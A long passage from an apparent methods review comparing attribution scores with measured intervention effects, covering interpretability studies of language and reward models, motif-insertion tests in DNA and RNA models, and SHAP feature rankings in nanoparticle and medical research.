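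Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four language models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the judgement. They moved these neurons' activations in steps from their values on one statement towards those on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and measured how the contributions of 81 later components changed. Of these components, 68 responded roughly linearly, whereas a backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal is weak enough. Of the 68, 52 worked against the key neurons and 16 reinforced them. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 components because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the sample is not random. In these components, at least, compensation is a regular part of the computation, and it makes direct effects a poor guide to total effects even for small changes.

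### Attribution and patching in two reward models

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared the two effects in reward models, which developers use to train language models by scoring their answers. A reward model produces a single number, so its output divides into one direct contribution per component. Nadaf studied two models, Skywork and ArmoRM, each with 32 layers. Each layer has an attention part and a neuron part, so each model has 64 components.

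Nadaf measured the effects by activation patching, replacing one component's activations on a preferred answer with its activations on a rejected answer to the same prompt and recording the change in reward. The table shows the rank correlations between the sizes of the direct contributions and the sizes of these effects, for one pair of answers per quality.

| Reward model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety |
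|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 |
| ArmoRM | −0.282 | 0.125 | 0.075 |

The highest of the six correlations is 0.125, and four are negative. For helpfulness in Skywork, the last three neuron layers had the largest attributions, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 units of reward, but patching them had almost no effect. The first two neuron layers and the first attention layer had the largest patching effects, at 30.31, 11.53 and 6.09. For correctness, attention layers in the first half of the network had the largest effects.

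Ranking components by direct contribution shows which ones add directly to the reward at the final position, where the model computes it, while ranking them by patching shows which ones the reward depends on. An early layer turns words into representations that all the later layers use, so replacing its output can change what they all compute, even if little of that output points in the direction of the reward.

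But some of the disagreement comes from the design of the comparison. The attribution covers only the last token of the answer, while patching replaces a component's activations at every token. Patching the first neuron layer therefore alters the model's representation of the entire answer. This changes the reward by 30.31, almost five times the average difference of 6.4 between preferred and rejected answers for helpfulness. If patching only made the preferred answer look like the rejected one, the reward should change by about the difference between their rewards, so patching this layer probably also disrupted the model.

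Nadaf suggests that late layers have little effect because other paths compensate for them. This can't explain the result for the last neuron layer, because no layer comes after it. Apart from the effect of the final normalisation, swapping its output should change the reward by the difference between its contributions to the two answers. The layer may contribute about the same amount to both answers. Its attribution would then be large because it is measured against zero, and its effect would be small because it is measured against the other answer. Alternatively, the attribution may be inaccurate because it leaves out the final normalisation. For ArmoRM, the attribution also relies on an approximation, since the model combines 19 scores with weights that depend on the prompt, and Nadaf used their plain average.

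The direct-contribution results also cover many more pairs than the patching results. The last neuron layer was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs in each of the three qualities, in both models. The patching results come from one pair per quality, and patching all 64 components took about half an hour per pair. Nadaf accepts that the individual correlations describe particular examples. They show that direct contributions can rank components' effects very poorly for single inputs, but they don't show whether the same is true of contributions averaged over many pairs.

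### Splitting activations into learned features

A whole layer, or even a single neuron, often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore also score features that a second network has learned from the model's activations. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, which approximates an activation $h$ as

$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i.$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, each $a_i$ is the strength of one learned feature on the current input, and $b$ is a constant. Training rewards the autoencoder for reconstructing $h$ accurately with few nonzero strengths. Many of the features respond to something a person can recognise, such as a place or a tone of voice. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, and Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported extracting millions of features from the model's middle layer.

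Researchers can ablate a learned feature by setting $a_i$ to zero, rebuilding the activation and running the later layers. They can also steer with the feature by adding a chosen amount to $a_i$. Both interventions measure a total effect, so researchers can use them to test directly whether features with larger attributions have larger effects.

### SHAP values for a sentiment probe

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) ran this test on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They gave it single-sentence film reviews and split the activations of one middle layer into 32,768 learned features. GPT-2 does not label reviews, so they trained two probes, small separate models that predict from these features whether a review is positive. The linear probe was right 76% of the time, and the other, a small neural network, was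 right 74% of the time. They then computed SHAP values, integrated gradients, and the gradient times the input's distance from a baseline for the probes' outputs.

Each effect is how far steering with a feature at the last token moved GPT-2's own preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. Effects were measured for 116 features that had a nonzero weight in the linear probe and were active in at least 5% of the sentences used to choose them. The amount added was scaled to each feature's typical strength. The table shows rank correlations between the average attributions and these effects, first ignoring signs and then keeping them.

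| Probe | Score | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear | Probe weight | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Neural network | Integrated gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Neural network | Gradient times distance from baseline | 0.197 | −0.031 |

Only the correlations of 0.256, 0.279, 0.278 and 0.410 remained significant after correction for the number of tests. For a linear probe, the three attribution methods give identical scores. A correlation of 0.28 means one ranking accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other. SHAP therefore ranked features by effect size better than chance, but not well enough to select individual features reliably. Smaller samples were even less informative. With 20 random features and steering at every token, one sample gave a correlation of −0.083 for the linear probe, while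 the average over ten samples was 0.264.

In the neural network probe, the attribution methods agreed with one another much more than with the measured effects. The rank correlation was 0.42 between SHAP and the gradient score, 0.62 between SHAP and integrated gradients, and 0.80 between integrated gradients and the gradient score. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is not evidence that a ranking orders effects correctly.

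### Averages that keep their signs

The averages in this study differ from the usual mean absolute attribution. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the SHAP values with their signs over 2,000 sentences and dropped the sign only afterwards, when they ranked features by size. For the linear probe, the average for feature $i$ is

$$\Phi_i = w_i\,(\bar a_i^{\text{test}} - \bar a_i^{\text{background}}),$$

where $w_i$ is the probe's weight and the two means are the feature's average strength in the test sentences and in the 100 background sentences that serve as the baseline. Both sets are random samples from the same collection of reviews. With large enough samples, the means would be equal and every feature would score zero.

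The remainder is mostly sampling error. For example, a feature with a probe weight of 2 might have a strength of 1 in half of all sentences and 0 in the rest. In a background of 100 sentences, its mean strength will typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.05. The feature's score is 0.1 if the background mean is 0.45 and −0.1 if it is 0.55, so the sign depends on which sentences the researchers drew. The mean absolute SHAP value would be 1 in both cases.

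This explains why the linear probe's average SHAP values had no directional correlation with the effects, although its weights had a directional correlation of 0.410. The sizes of these averages still contain some information, because a feature with a larger weight or a more variable strength tends to have a larger sampling error. The same chance differences affect all three attribution methods, which probably makes them agree more with one another. A ranking by mean absolute SHAP might have predicted the effects better, but the study did not test one.

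The same caution applies to the comparison between single-sentence scores and average scores. For each of 100 sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed collected the 20 features with the largest SHAP values in that sentence and the 20 with the largest average SHAP values. They ablated each feature in that sentence and correlated the effects with both kinds of score.

| Probe | Features compared | Size, single sentence | Size, average | Direction, single sentence | Direction, average |
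|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | All | 0.414 | −0.269 | 0.135 | −0.158 |
| Linear | Active only | 0.202 | 0.285 | 0.144 | −0.311 |
| Neural network | All | 0.345 | −0.223 | 0.102 | −0.239 |
| Neural network | Active only | 0.077 | 0.371 | 0.094 | −0.438 |

Among active features, average scores predicted effect size about as well as single-sentence scores in the linear probe and clearly better in the neural network. Single-sentence scores seem far better when inactive features are included, because the SHAP values for a sentence, unlike the averages, reflect which features are active in it. Ablating a feature that is already at zero changes nothing, and most features with large averages are inactive in any one sentence.

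The averages did worse on direction in every row. The gap between the two kinds of score is statistically significant across sentences, but all 100 sentences share the same averages and background sample, so an unlucky set of signs would recur in every sentence. Only new background samples could show whether the averages really tend to give the wrong direction.

### Words added and words removed

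Xie and Al-Moubayed also made edits with a known effect on sentiment. They deleted the only word that expressed sentiment from each of 100 sentences, and added a short clause, such as "it was wonderful", to each of 100 neutral sentences. GPT-2's preference between the two test words moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions and 70% of the additions. They then checked whether attributions could pick out the learned features whose activations had changed.

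The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen changed feature scores higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5. For added words, SHAP reached 0.792 with both single-sentence scores and averages. For deleted words, it reached 0.520 with single-sentence scores and 0.509 with averages. For added words, single-sentence SHAP values also correlated more strongly with the effects of ablating features in the edited sentence (0.536, against 0.254 for deleted words).

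Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that deleting a word changes many features by amounts too small to detect. A simpler explanation is that they scored the edited sentence, where an added word's features are active but a deleted word's features are often at zero. Added clauses also always come at the end of the sentence, next to the last token, where the researchers read the features, while a deleted word could have been anywhere. The experiment shows that these scores can miss a cause that is absent from the input, but it doesn't show whether they miss it because it is absent or because it was farther from the last token.

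### Attributions for the model's own output

The design's main weakness is that the attributions explain the probe while the effects come from GPT-2. The probe can rely on a feature that GPT-2 hardly uses when predicting the next word, in which case even a perfect explanation of the probe would poorly predict GPT-2's behaviour.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a minimal example. Two activations always have the same value, and a model's output equals the second one. A probe that reads only the first activation predicts the output perfectly and gives that activation a weight of 1, yet changing it has no effect on the model's output. Ordinary inputs can't reveal the error because the two activations never differ on them. The gradient of the model's output can, since it is 0 for the first activation and 1 for the second.

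Guo and colleagues compared probe weights with such gradients in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1, on tasks such as naming capitals and subtracting numbers. When they steered a model slightly with a learned feature, the effect almost exactly matched the one predicted from the gradient, as expected, since a gradient measures the effect of a very small change. The probe weights they had selected for their size were typically more than a hundred times too large as estimates of this effect.

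Ablation is a harder test because it makes a larger change. Among ablations with some effect, the gradient forecast had the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, while the probe's forecast had the right sign in 17% to 35%. The probe scored below 50% partly because it read only the last token. It therefore forecast zero change for features that were active only earlier in the prompt, and a forecast of zero counted as wrong.

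Guo and colleagues also checked which scores ranked the feature with the largest steering effect first within each group of candidate features for a task. They steered each feature by an amount equal to its highest observed strength. Across the four models, the gradient ranked the right feature first in 16 of 28 groups, a statistical measure of association in 3, and the probe weight in 1. When they steered by five times that amount, the gradient's prediction of the effect was off by more than half for most features, which is consistent with gradient approximations being inaccurate for large changes.

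These scores were averages over prompts that shared a task, an answer and a length, which keeps the averaged effects similar. Guo and colleagues did not test SHAP, so their results cannot show how much of SHAP's weak performance in GPT-2 came from the probe. Their results show that attributions for the model's own output can predict the effects of interventions on learned features far better than a probe can, even with the same features and interventions.

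### Influence along every path

A score for the model's own output can also include the steps between a feature and that output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built graphs of how learned features affect one another on a single prompt. They replaced the model's neuron layers with a transcoder, a network that reproduces those layers' outputs using sparse features. They also fixed the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values for the prompt, so that each feature's direct influence on a later one is linear. The graph records this influence as the earlier feature's strength times the connection's weight.

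To score a feature's influence on the output, they drop the signs of the connections and rescale them so that the inputs to each feature sum to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, total influence is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I.$$

The first term counts direct connections, the second counts paths of two steps, and so on. Suppose features P, Q and R supply 10%, 60% and 30% of the direct input to the output, and Q receives all its input from P. Q has the largest direct attribution, but P has the largest influence, at 0.1 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.7. That matches the effect of ablation in this small graph, because removing P also removes Q.

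On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. Influence summed over all paths predicted the effect best, followed by direct attribution and then by how active the feature was. They also measured how each ablation affected later features, and the rank correlation between influence and these effects averaged 0.72. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports comparable accuracy from a related test on an image-generating model.

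The figure of 0.72 concerns effects on other features within a prompt rather than averaged effects on the model's choice of words, so it can't be compared directly with the correlation of about 0.28 in GPT-2 Small. The experiments behind it also kept the attention patterns fixed, as the graph does. Ameisen and colleagues point out that under these conditions an intervention is almost certain to confirm a direct connection, so the real test is its effect further along the path.

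Keeping attention fixed removes one way a model can compensate for an intervention. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied a prompt in which Claude 3.5 Haiku has to repeat the name "Sally" after the word "Aunt". They had to intervene on 3% to 10% of the model's attention heads to stop it from repeating the name. When they fixed the attention patterns of all the other heads, intervening on fewer than half as many was enough. They suspect that later heads otherwise take over. The original graph for this prompt showed that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but it didn't show why the model attended to that word.

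Dropping the signs also hides effects that cancel. If a feature raises the output by 5 directly and lowers it by 5 through a later feature, ablating it leaves the output unchanged, but its influence score counts both paths as positive. Ahmad and colleagues found opposing components, which would make this kind of error common wherever they occur.

The sizes of effects also became less accurate over more layers. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes in the original model and in its replacement, then compared the results layer by layer. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the squared error was about 40% of the size of the true change. After more layers, the directions gradually became less similar and the sizes diverged severely. The researchers suspect the fixed normalisation factors are the cause. In their case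 studies, setting a feature to zero often changed the output too little, so they set it to a negative multiple of its original value. An influence score can therefore help find important features, but it is a poor estimate of how much the output will change.

### Averaging connections over data

All of these graphs describe single prompts. Ameisen and colleagues also looked for connections that hold across prompts, beginning with the fixed weight $V_{ij}$ between an earlier feature $i$ and a later feature $j$. Ranking connections by this weight worked badly. Millions of features share the same residual stream, so many pairs have large weights by accident. Some of these pairs are never active together, so the connection between them has no effect on ordinary text, however large its weight. In a sample of about 150 million tokens, a considerable share of even the largest positive weights were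 between features that were never active together.

Their remedy was to average attributions over data. One version averages the contribution of feature $i$ over the tokens, counting it only where feature $j$ is active. Another gives more weight to tokens where $j$ is strongly active:

$$V^{\text{avg}}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}.$$

If two features are never active together, the average is zero and the accidental connection disappears. For a feature that promotes the names of games, the connections with the highest averages were much easier to interpret than those with the largest raw weights.

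The averages also distorted the ranking. Some connections with extremely small weights ranked near the top because their features were so often active together, while inhibitory connections almost vanished. Suppose feature $i$ has a weight of −10 on feature $j$ and switches it off completely whenever $i$ is active. The two are never active at the same time, so the average is zero, although removing $i$ could switch $j$ on. Such connections matter in practice. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found that features for familiar names keep features for declining to answer switched off.

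Ameisen and colleagues had more success when they restricted the features instead of averaging over all text. Using 10,000 addition problems, they kept only features active on at least 10 of the problems, and most of the remaining connections made arithmetical sense. They judged the connections from both approaches mainly by whether people could interpret them. They did not compare the averaged scores with the average effects of interventions, so it is unknown whether a connection with a larger average score also has a larger effect.

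## Inserting DNA and RNA patterns to measure their effect

Researchers who work with DNA and RNA can directly measure the average effect of a short pattern on a model's output. They insert the pattern into many sequences, run the model on each sequence with and without it, and average the change in the output. Sometimes they can repeat the test in living cells.

The models in this field take a sequence of nucleotides as input, written with the letters A, C, G and T (RNA has U in place of T). They predict something that biologists have measured, such as how strongly a protein binds to the sequence or how active a gene is. Many proteins recognise short recurring patterns called motifs. For example, the protein RBFOX1 binds to RNA that contains UGCAUG.

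### Finding motifs in attribution maps

An attribution map gives every letter of one sequence a score, usually drawn as the letter's height, and a stretch of tall letters suggests a motif. The most direct method is in silico mutagenesis, which replaces each letter in turn with each of the other three and records the change in the output. This takes $3L$ model runs for a sequence of $L$ letters, as *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture* (2023) points out, so researchers often use gradients, integrated gradients or DeepLIFT instead. *deepTFBS* (2025), which predicts where proteins bind to plant DNA, uses integrated gradients and treats letters with higher scores as more important.

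The height of a motif depends on the rest of the sequence. In *Global importance analysis* (2021), Koo, Majdandzic and colleagues found this in networks that predict how strongly proteins bind to RNA. For the protein RBFOX1, one intact copy of UGCAUG was enough for a high predicted score, but a sequence with no intact copy also scored highly because it had several imperfect ones. For another protein, VTS1, the motif appeared in both high-scoring and low-scoring sequences. RNA can fold back on itself into a hairpin, with a paired stem and an open loop. The motif lay in the loop in the high-scoring sequences and in the stem in the low-scoring ones.

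### Averaging the effect of an inserted pattern

To separate a motif from its surroundings, Koo and colleagues write it into many background sequences. Let $b_n$ be a background sequence and $b_n^m$ the same sequence with motif $m$ written over the letters at a chosen position. The global importance of the motif is

$$\hat I(m) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(f(b_n^m)-f(b_n)\big).$$

Each term is the change in the model's output when the motif replaces whatever was at that position in one sequence. This change is the motif's effect in that sequence, and the average is its effect over the whole set.

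A small example shows how inserting motifs differs from reading letter heights. Suppose a model adds up contributions from two places in a sequence. At the first, motif P adds 3 to the output, but only if all six of its letters are correct. At the second, each correct letter of the four-letter motif Q adds 1.5. The background sequences are random, with all four bases equally common.

| Quantity | P | Q |
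|---|---|---|
| Effect of changing one letter of an intact motif | 3 | 1.5 |
| SHAP value of one letter | 0.5 | 1.125 |
| Sum of the motif's SHAP values | 3 | 4.5 |
| Effect of inserting the motif | 3 | 4.5 |

A map made by changing single letters shows P twice as tall as Q, although inserting Q has the larger effect. Inserting Q adds 4.5 instead of 6 because a random background already matches one of Q's four letters on average. The figures for P in the last three rows are very slightly too high because one random background in 4,096 already contains P.

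Koo and colleagues argue that scoring a motif from an attribution map assumes that its letters contribute independently. That is true when the map scores single-letter changes, but the table shows that exact SHAP values can be summed even when the letters of P affect the output only in combination. The sum equals the insertion effect whenever the motif doesn't interact with the rest of the sequence and both calculations use the same backgrounds. If it does interact, SHAP assigns part of the interaction to the surrounding letters, and the two numbers can differ.

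Global importance also differs from a mean absolute attribution in that global importance doesn't depend on how common a motif is. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TSPTFBS 2.0*, studied a maize protein whose main motif appeared in 46% of the sequences it binds. A second motif appeared in only 10% of them, but its global importance was high when they inserted it into 1,000 sequences that the protein doesn't bind.

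### Tests on RNA-binding proteins

Koo and colleagues trained a separate network for each of 244 laboratory experiments, which together covered 207 proteins. Each experiment measured binding to about 241,000 short RNA sequences, half of which they kept for testing. The average correlation between predicted and measured binding was 0.69.

For the protein RBFOX1, they inserted every possible six-letter pattern into the backgrounds, and UGCAUG had the largest effect. They then changed UGCAUG one letter at a time. The effects of these variants correlated significantly with how strongly the protein bound them in an independent laboratory experiment ($p = 0.0015$). In this case, ranking patterns by their average effect on the model also gave information about the real protein.

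They also inserted one, two and three copies of the motif. Each copy added about the same amount to the predicted binding, unless two copies were so close together that proteins would get in each other's way. The same was true of AGAAUG, an imperfect version of the motif. Most of the other networks also roughly added up the effects of repeated motifs.

One large effect may come from a flaw in the data rather than from the proteins. Maps from many of the networks had tall Gs and Cs near the RNA's 3′ end. When Koo and colleagues inserted GCGCGC there, in sequences that already had a strong motif in the middle, the predicted binding rose in nearly all the experiments. They don't know why, but suggest that several steps of the laboratory procedure could have caused it. Either way, the insertion test correctly measured what the networks respond to.

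### How backgrounds can mislead

The ranking of two motifs can depend on the choice of backgrounds. Suppose one motif adds 4 to the output when inserted in a hairpin loop and nothing elsewhere, while another adds 1 everywhere. If the insertion site lies in a loop in 10% of the backgrounds, the first motif's effect averages 0.4 and it ranks second. If the site lies in a loop in half of them, the effect averages 2 and the motif ranks first. The formula also averages signed effects, so positive and negative effects in different backgrounds can cancel.

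For VTS1, Koo and colleagues designed background sequences that fold into a hairpin. Inserting the motif in the loop raised the predicted binding more than inserting it in the stem. A single average over random sequences would have hidden this difference.

If a background already contains the motif, inserting another copy won't raise the output if it is already at its maximum. Artificial backgrounds avoid this problem but may not resemble the training data. For example, shuffling the letters of real sequences keeps the share of each letter but destroys longer patterns.

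Koo and colleagues repeated their main tests with seven kinds of background: sequences drawn from the letter frequencies at each position, two kinds of shuffled sequence, and real sequences from each quarter of the range of measured binding. The results were consistent. They attribute this consistency to the unusually diverse sequences in the binding experiments, and warn that results may depend more on the choice of background with other data. The additive response to repeated motifs probably also contributed, since a copy already in the background doesn't reduce the effect of a new one.

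Inserting motifs is still common. *Refining sequence-to-activity models by increasing model resolution* (2026) extracts motifs from DeepSHAP maps and inserts them into 4,000 shuffled sequences. The software *inMOTIFin* (2026) generates background sequences with a chosen share of G and C and inserts motifs into them.

### Slopes that no valid sequence can follow

Gradient maps of DNA contain an error caused by how the letters are encoded for the network. Each position is four numbers, with 1 for the letter present and 0 for the other three. These numbers sum to 1 at every position in the training data, so training doesn't determine how the network's output should change if all four rise together.

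Suppose someone adds $3\,(x_A+x_C+x_G+x_T-1)$ to a model's output. The term is zero for every real sequence, so no prediction changes, but all four slopes at that position rise by 3. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, remove this component by subtracting the average of the four slopes at each position $l$:

$$G^{\text{corrected}}_{l,a} = G_{l,a}-\frac14\sum_{b}G_{l,b}.$$

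Here $G_{l,a}$ is the slope for letter $a$. The correction can reverse the ranking of two positions. In this example, both contain an A.

| | Slope for A | C | G | T | Score of the A | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| Position 2 | 0.9 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The corrected score is a gradient-based estimate of how much the output would fall if a random letter replaced the one present. Without the correction, the score doesn't correspond to any change anyone could make to a real sequence. In silico mutagenesis doesn't need the correction because every altered sequence is valid.

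The correction helps more when a gradient points further away from the valid sequences. At an angle of 60 degrees, it halves the gradient's length. Majdandzic and colleagues found angles above 60 degrees at 5% to 15% of positions, and above 30 degrees at 20% to 40%. They inserted known motifs into simulated DNA, trained several networks to recognise certain combinations of them, and checked how well the maps matched the motifs' locations. The correction consistently improved the match for gradients, integrated gradients and two related methods.

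They call the improvement substantial, but an earlier version of the work, Majdandzic and Koo (2021), *Statistical correction of input gradients for black box models*, calls it "small, but significant". The earlier paper explains that most gradients already point nearly along the valid sequences, so there is little to remove. The large improvements occurred mainly at positions with large angles. These tests measure whether scores fall in the right places within single sequences, so they don't show how much better the corrected scores rank motifs by effect. The correction takes little computation, and Majdandzic and colleagues rarely saw it make a map look worse. *A scalable approach to investigating sequence-to-function predictions from personal genomes* (2026) applies it before searching for motifs.

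### Averaged attributions in a plant model

In *A deep learning model captures position-specific effects of plant regulatory sequences*, Rockenbach, Zanini and colleagues (2026) compared averaged attributions with two kinds of intervention. Their network predicts how active a gene is in oilseed rape from 12,400 DNA letters around the gene's start and end. It explained a little over half of the variation in activity for gene families left out of training. The researchers computed SHAP values using shuffled copies of each sequence as the baseline, then averaged the absolute values at each position over many genes.

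The averages were higher just inside the gene's two ends than outside them. But when the team replaced whole regions with random letters, the region before the gene's start mattered most by far. The team calls these results seemingly contradictory and notes that the regions differ in length. Dividing by length removes most of the conflict. The table assumes that the network explained 55% of the variation with intact sequences, which is consistent with the reported losses.

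| Randomised region | Length in letters | Variation still explained | Loss in points | Loss per 1,000 letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the start | 5,000 | 11% | 44 | 9 |
| Just after the start | 1,200 | 36% | 19 | 16 |
| Just before the end | 1,200 | 48% | 7 | 6 |
| After the end | 5,000 | 45% | 10 | 2 |

At both ends of the gene, the model loses more accuracy per letter for the inner region than for the outer one, which agrees with the averaged attributions. The team had also blanked out the protein-coding parts of each gene, so the inner regions contain even fewer usable letters than the table shows. A region can therefore have a high average attribution per letter but a small total effect.

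The two measures still capture different things, because the randomisation test measures accuracy instead of the change in output. Rockenbach and colleagues suspect that averaged attributions favour features with strong, consistent effects. A feature that raised the predicted activity of every gene equally would score highly against shuffled sequences, but it couldn't help the network tell active genes from inactive ones.

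Dropping the signs may also have inflated some scores, because the team added up the absolute scores of all four letters at each position. If the slopes for the real letter and the shuffled one are both 2.9, swapping them has no effect, and their scores of 2.9 and −2.9 correctly add up to zero, but their absolute values add up to 5.8. Subtracting the average slope first would prevent this, but the team's formula omits this step.

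For the second intervention, they inserted motifs from 15 families of transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on or off. They tried every position within 500 letters of a gene's start or end and took the median change in predicted activity. Inserting almost anything just after a gene's start lowered the predicted activity, probably because it overwrote something useful, so they compared each motif with random letters and with a scrambled version of itself.

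The controls changed the conclusions for some families. Motifs of the AP2/EREBP family raised the predicted activity just after the start, but scrambled or reversed versions had effects 42% to 119% as large, so the network was probably responding mostly to the motifs' many Gs and Cs. For the TCP family, the altered versions had only 8% to 23% of the effect, so the exact pattern mattered much more.

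GATA-family motifs raised the predicted activity only when the team inserted them within a few hundred letters after the start. Earlier laboratory experiments found the same restriction in several plant species. None of the other families has such extensive experimental support, so this match does not confirm the large effect predicted for TCP motifs.

### Tests in plants and human cells

Cheng and colleagues found a case where high attribution scores were a poor guide to the effect of removing a stretch of DNA. They used networks that predict protein binding to study the DNA that controls *IPA1*, a rice gene that affects the plant's shape and yield. DeepLIFT gave high scores to a stretch about 300 letters before the gene, but deleting or mutating it in the model's input gave little evidence that it was important. All three methods agreed that another stretch, about 120 letters before the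 gene, was important.

Other researchers had already edited both stretches in real plants. Removing the second increased both the number of shoots and the weight of the grain heads. Removing the first did not significantly change the weight of the heads, but it did increase the number of shoots, so the first stretch also had an effect in the plant. The comparison can't show which method ranked the stretches correctly, because the edits removed more than the highlighted letters and the networks predict the binding of maize proteins, not the activity of a rice gene.

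*MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon* (Krumwiede, Hollaus and colleagues, 2026) tested motifs more directly in human immune cells. It examined a repeated stretch of DNA that strongly activates an antiviral gene when cells lose the protein MORC3. The researchers used in silico mutagenesis on Enformer, a network that predicts how accessible DNA is to proteins. The letters with the largest effects formed four copies of one motif in each repeat. The researchers found a fifth copy by eye, which the scores had not highlighted.

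When they then replaced all the copies in laboratory DNA with random letters, the stretch no longer activated a test gene in cells without MORC3. Inserting 35 copies into an unrelated random sequence was enough to activate the gene in these cells.

The effect of each motif depended on how many others were present. In cells without MORC3, activation grew exponentially with the number of copies, unlike the additive response to RBFOX1 motifs. In ordinary cells, a few copies activated the gene slightly, but MORC3 began to suppress it once there were more than 15. Krumwiede and colleagues also trained one network on ordinary cells and another on cells without MORC3, then inserted between 1 and 35 copies into random genomic sequences. Only the network for ordinary cells predicted that large clusters would make the DNA less accessible, which is consistent with the laboratory results. Measuring the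 average effect of inserting a single copy would not have revealed this reversal.

The 35 copies in random DNA also had a weaker effect than the natural repeat. Krumwiede and colleagues suggest that other features of the repeat's sequence or structure add to the effect.

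## SHAP rankings in applied research

Most people who rank features by mean absolute SHAP work outside attribution research. They have trained a model on data from their own field and want to know which measurements to investigate or change. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) examines how business researchers use SHAP and LIME. It uses the term "strength interpretation" for their reading that a feature with a larger average is more important to the model. Many published studies go further and draw conclusions about patients or materials.

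### Design rules for lipid nanoparticles

Lipid nanoparticles are tiny fatty particles that carry RNA into cells, as in some COVID-19 vaccines. When injected into the bloodstream, they tend to collect in the liver, so researchers look for recipes that reach other organs. Mehradfar, Sepehri and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning*, collected 476 recipes from 81 published studies. About half gave their strongest signal in the liver. The team described each recipe with 808 features, mostly chemical descriptors of the ingredients, plus each ingredient's share of the mixture. They trained three models to predict whether a recipe's strongest signal would be in the liver: a logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

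For each model, the researchers ranked the features by their average absolute SHAP value over the 20% of recipes held out for testing. They then ordered the features by median rank across the three models. From this list and plots of individual SHAP values, they derived what they call design rules: a recipe meant for other organs should contain a relatively high share of ionizable lipid (the main active fat), little polymer-coated lipid, and ionizable lipids with amide groups. They add that the structural features offer guidance, not direct evidence of causes.

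Mehradfar and colleagues report that the models agree substantially on the top features, but the full list they give contains large differences. Features with equal scores share the average of their ranks.

| Feature | Final place | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ionizable lipid | 2 | 59 | 4 | 5 |
| Molecular complexity (BertzCT) | 7 | 735 | 9 | 6 |
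| Number of amide bonds | 9 | 15.5 | 2 | 36 |
| Number of amide groups | 10 | 15.5 | 11 | 92 |
| Charged surface area (PEOE VSA12) | 11 | 8 | 18 | 525.5 |

A rank of 525.5 is the average of places 243 to 808, so 566 features tied for last place in XGBoost. XGBoost almost certainly never used those features. They include the feature ranked 11th overall, which therefore has no effect on the output of the most accurate model. By the same reasoning, the logistic regression did not use molecular complexity, which ranked 7th. The median of three ranks does not show this because it does not depend on how low the lowest rank is.

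The two amide features have the same score in the logistic regression, which suggests that they contain the same information. In the random forest, however, one ranks 2nd and the other 11th. Neither rank shows how much amide content matters, because its attribution is split between the two features. To measure this, a chemist could add the two SHAP values for each recipe before averaging, or change both features together and rerun the model.

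Mehradfar and colleagues tested the ranking by retraining the models on only the top 20 features and measuring the probability that each model scores a randomly chosen liver recipe above a randomly chosen non-liver one. This probability stayed at 0.866 for the random forest, but fell from 0.874 to 0.851 for XGBoost and from 0.839 to 0.724 for the logistic regression. The top 20 therefore contain most of the information needed for prediction in the two tree-based models. But the test doesn't show that the 20 are in the right order, or that they are better than other sets of 20. Many of the 808 descriptors overlap, so a random set of 20 might also do fairly well, and the team did not report a comparison with one.

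They also compared their rules with laboratory results from a separate study, which comes much closer to testing real-world effects. In one comparison, two recipes had the same ingredients, but the second had more ionizable lipid (54.5% instead of 36.3%) and less cholesterol (39.9% instead of 59.9%). The liver's share of the protein produced fell from 60.8% to 47.9%, and the lungs' share rose from 2.3% to 21.4%. This supports the direction of the proposed change. It can't show which ingredient mattered more, because the ingredients' proportions must add up to 100% and several changed at once. The liver remained the main site of protein production with both recipes, so both would belong to the same class under the labels used to train the models.

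A second comparison, between averages of two groups of recipes, provides even less evidence about ionizable lipid. Its share rose by only about 2 percentage points, while the share of helper lipid, which ranks 50th on the list, rose by about 10.

### Rankings in medical studies

*Compare the prognosis of pancreatic cancer patients with different treatment modalities* (2025) presents SHAP bar charts for three models of patients' survival. It says SHAP values reveal each feature's positive or negative impact on predictions, "thereby clarifying their role in different outcomes". The calculation supports the claim about predictions, but it doesn't measure a feature's effect on patients' actual outcomes.

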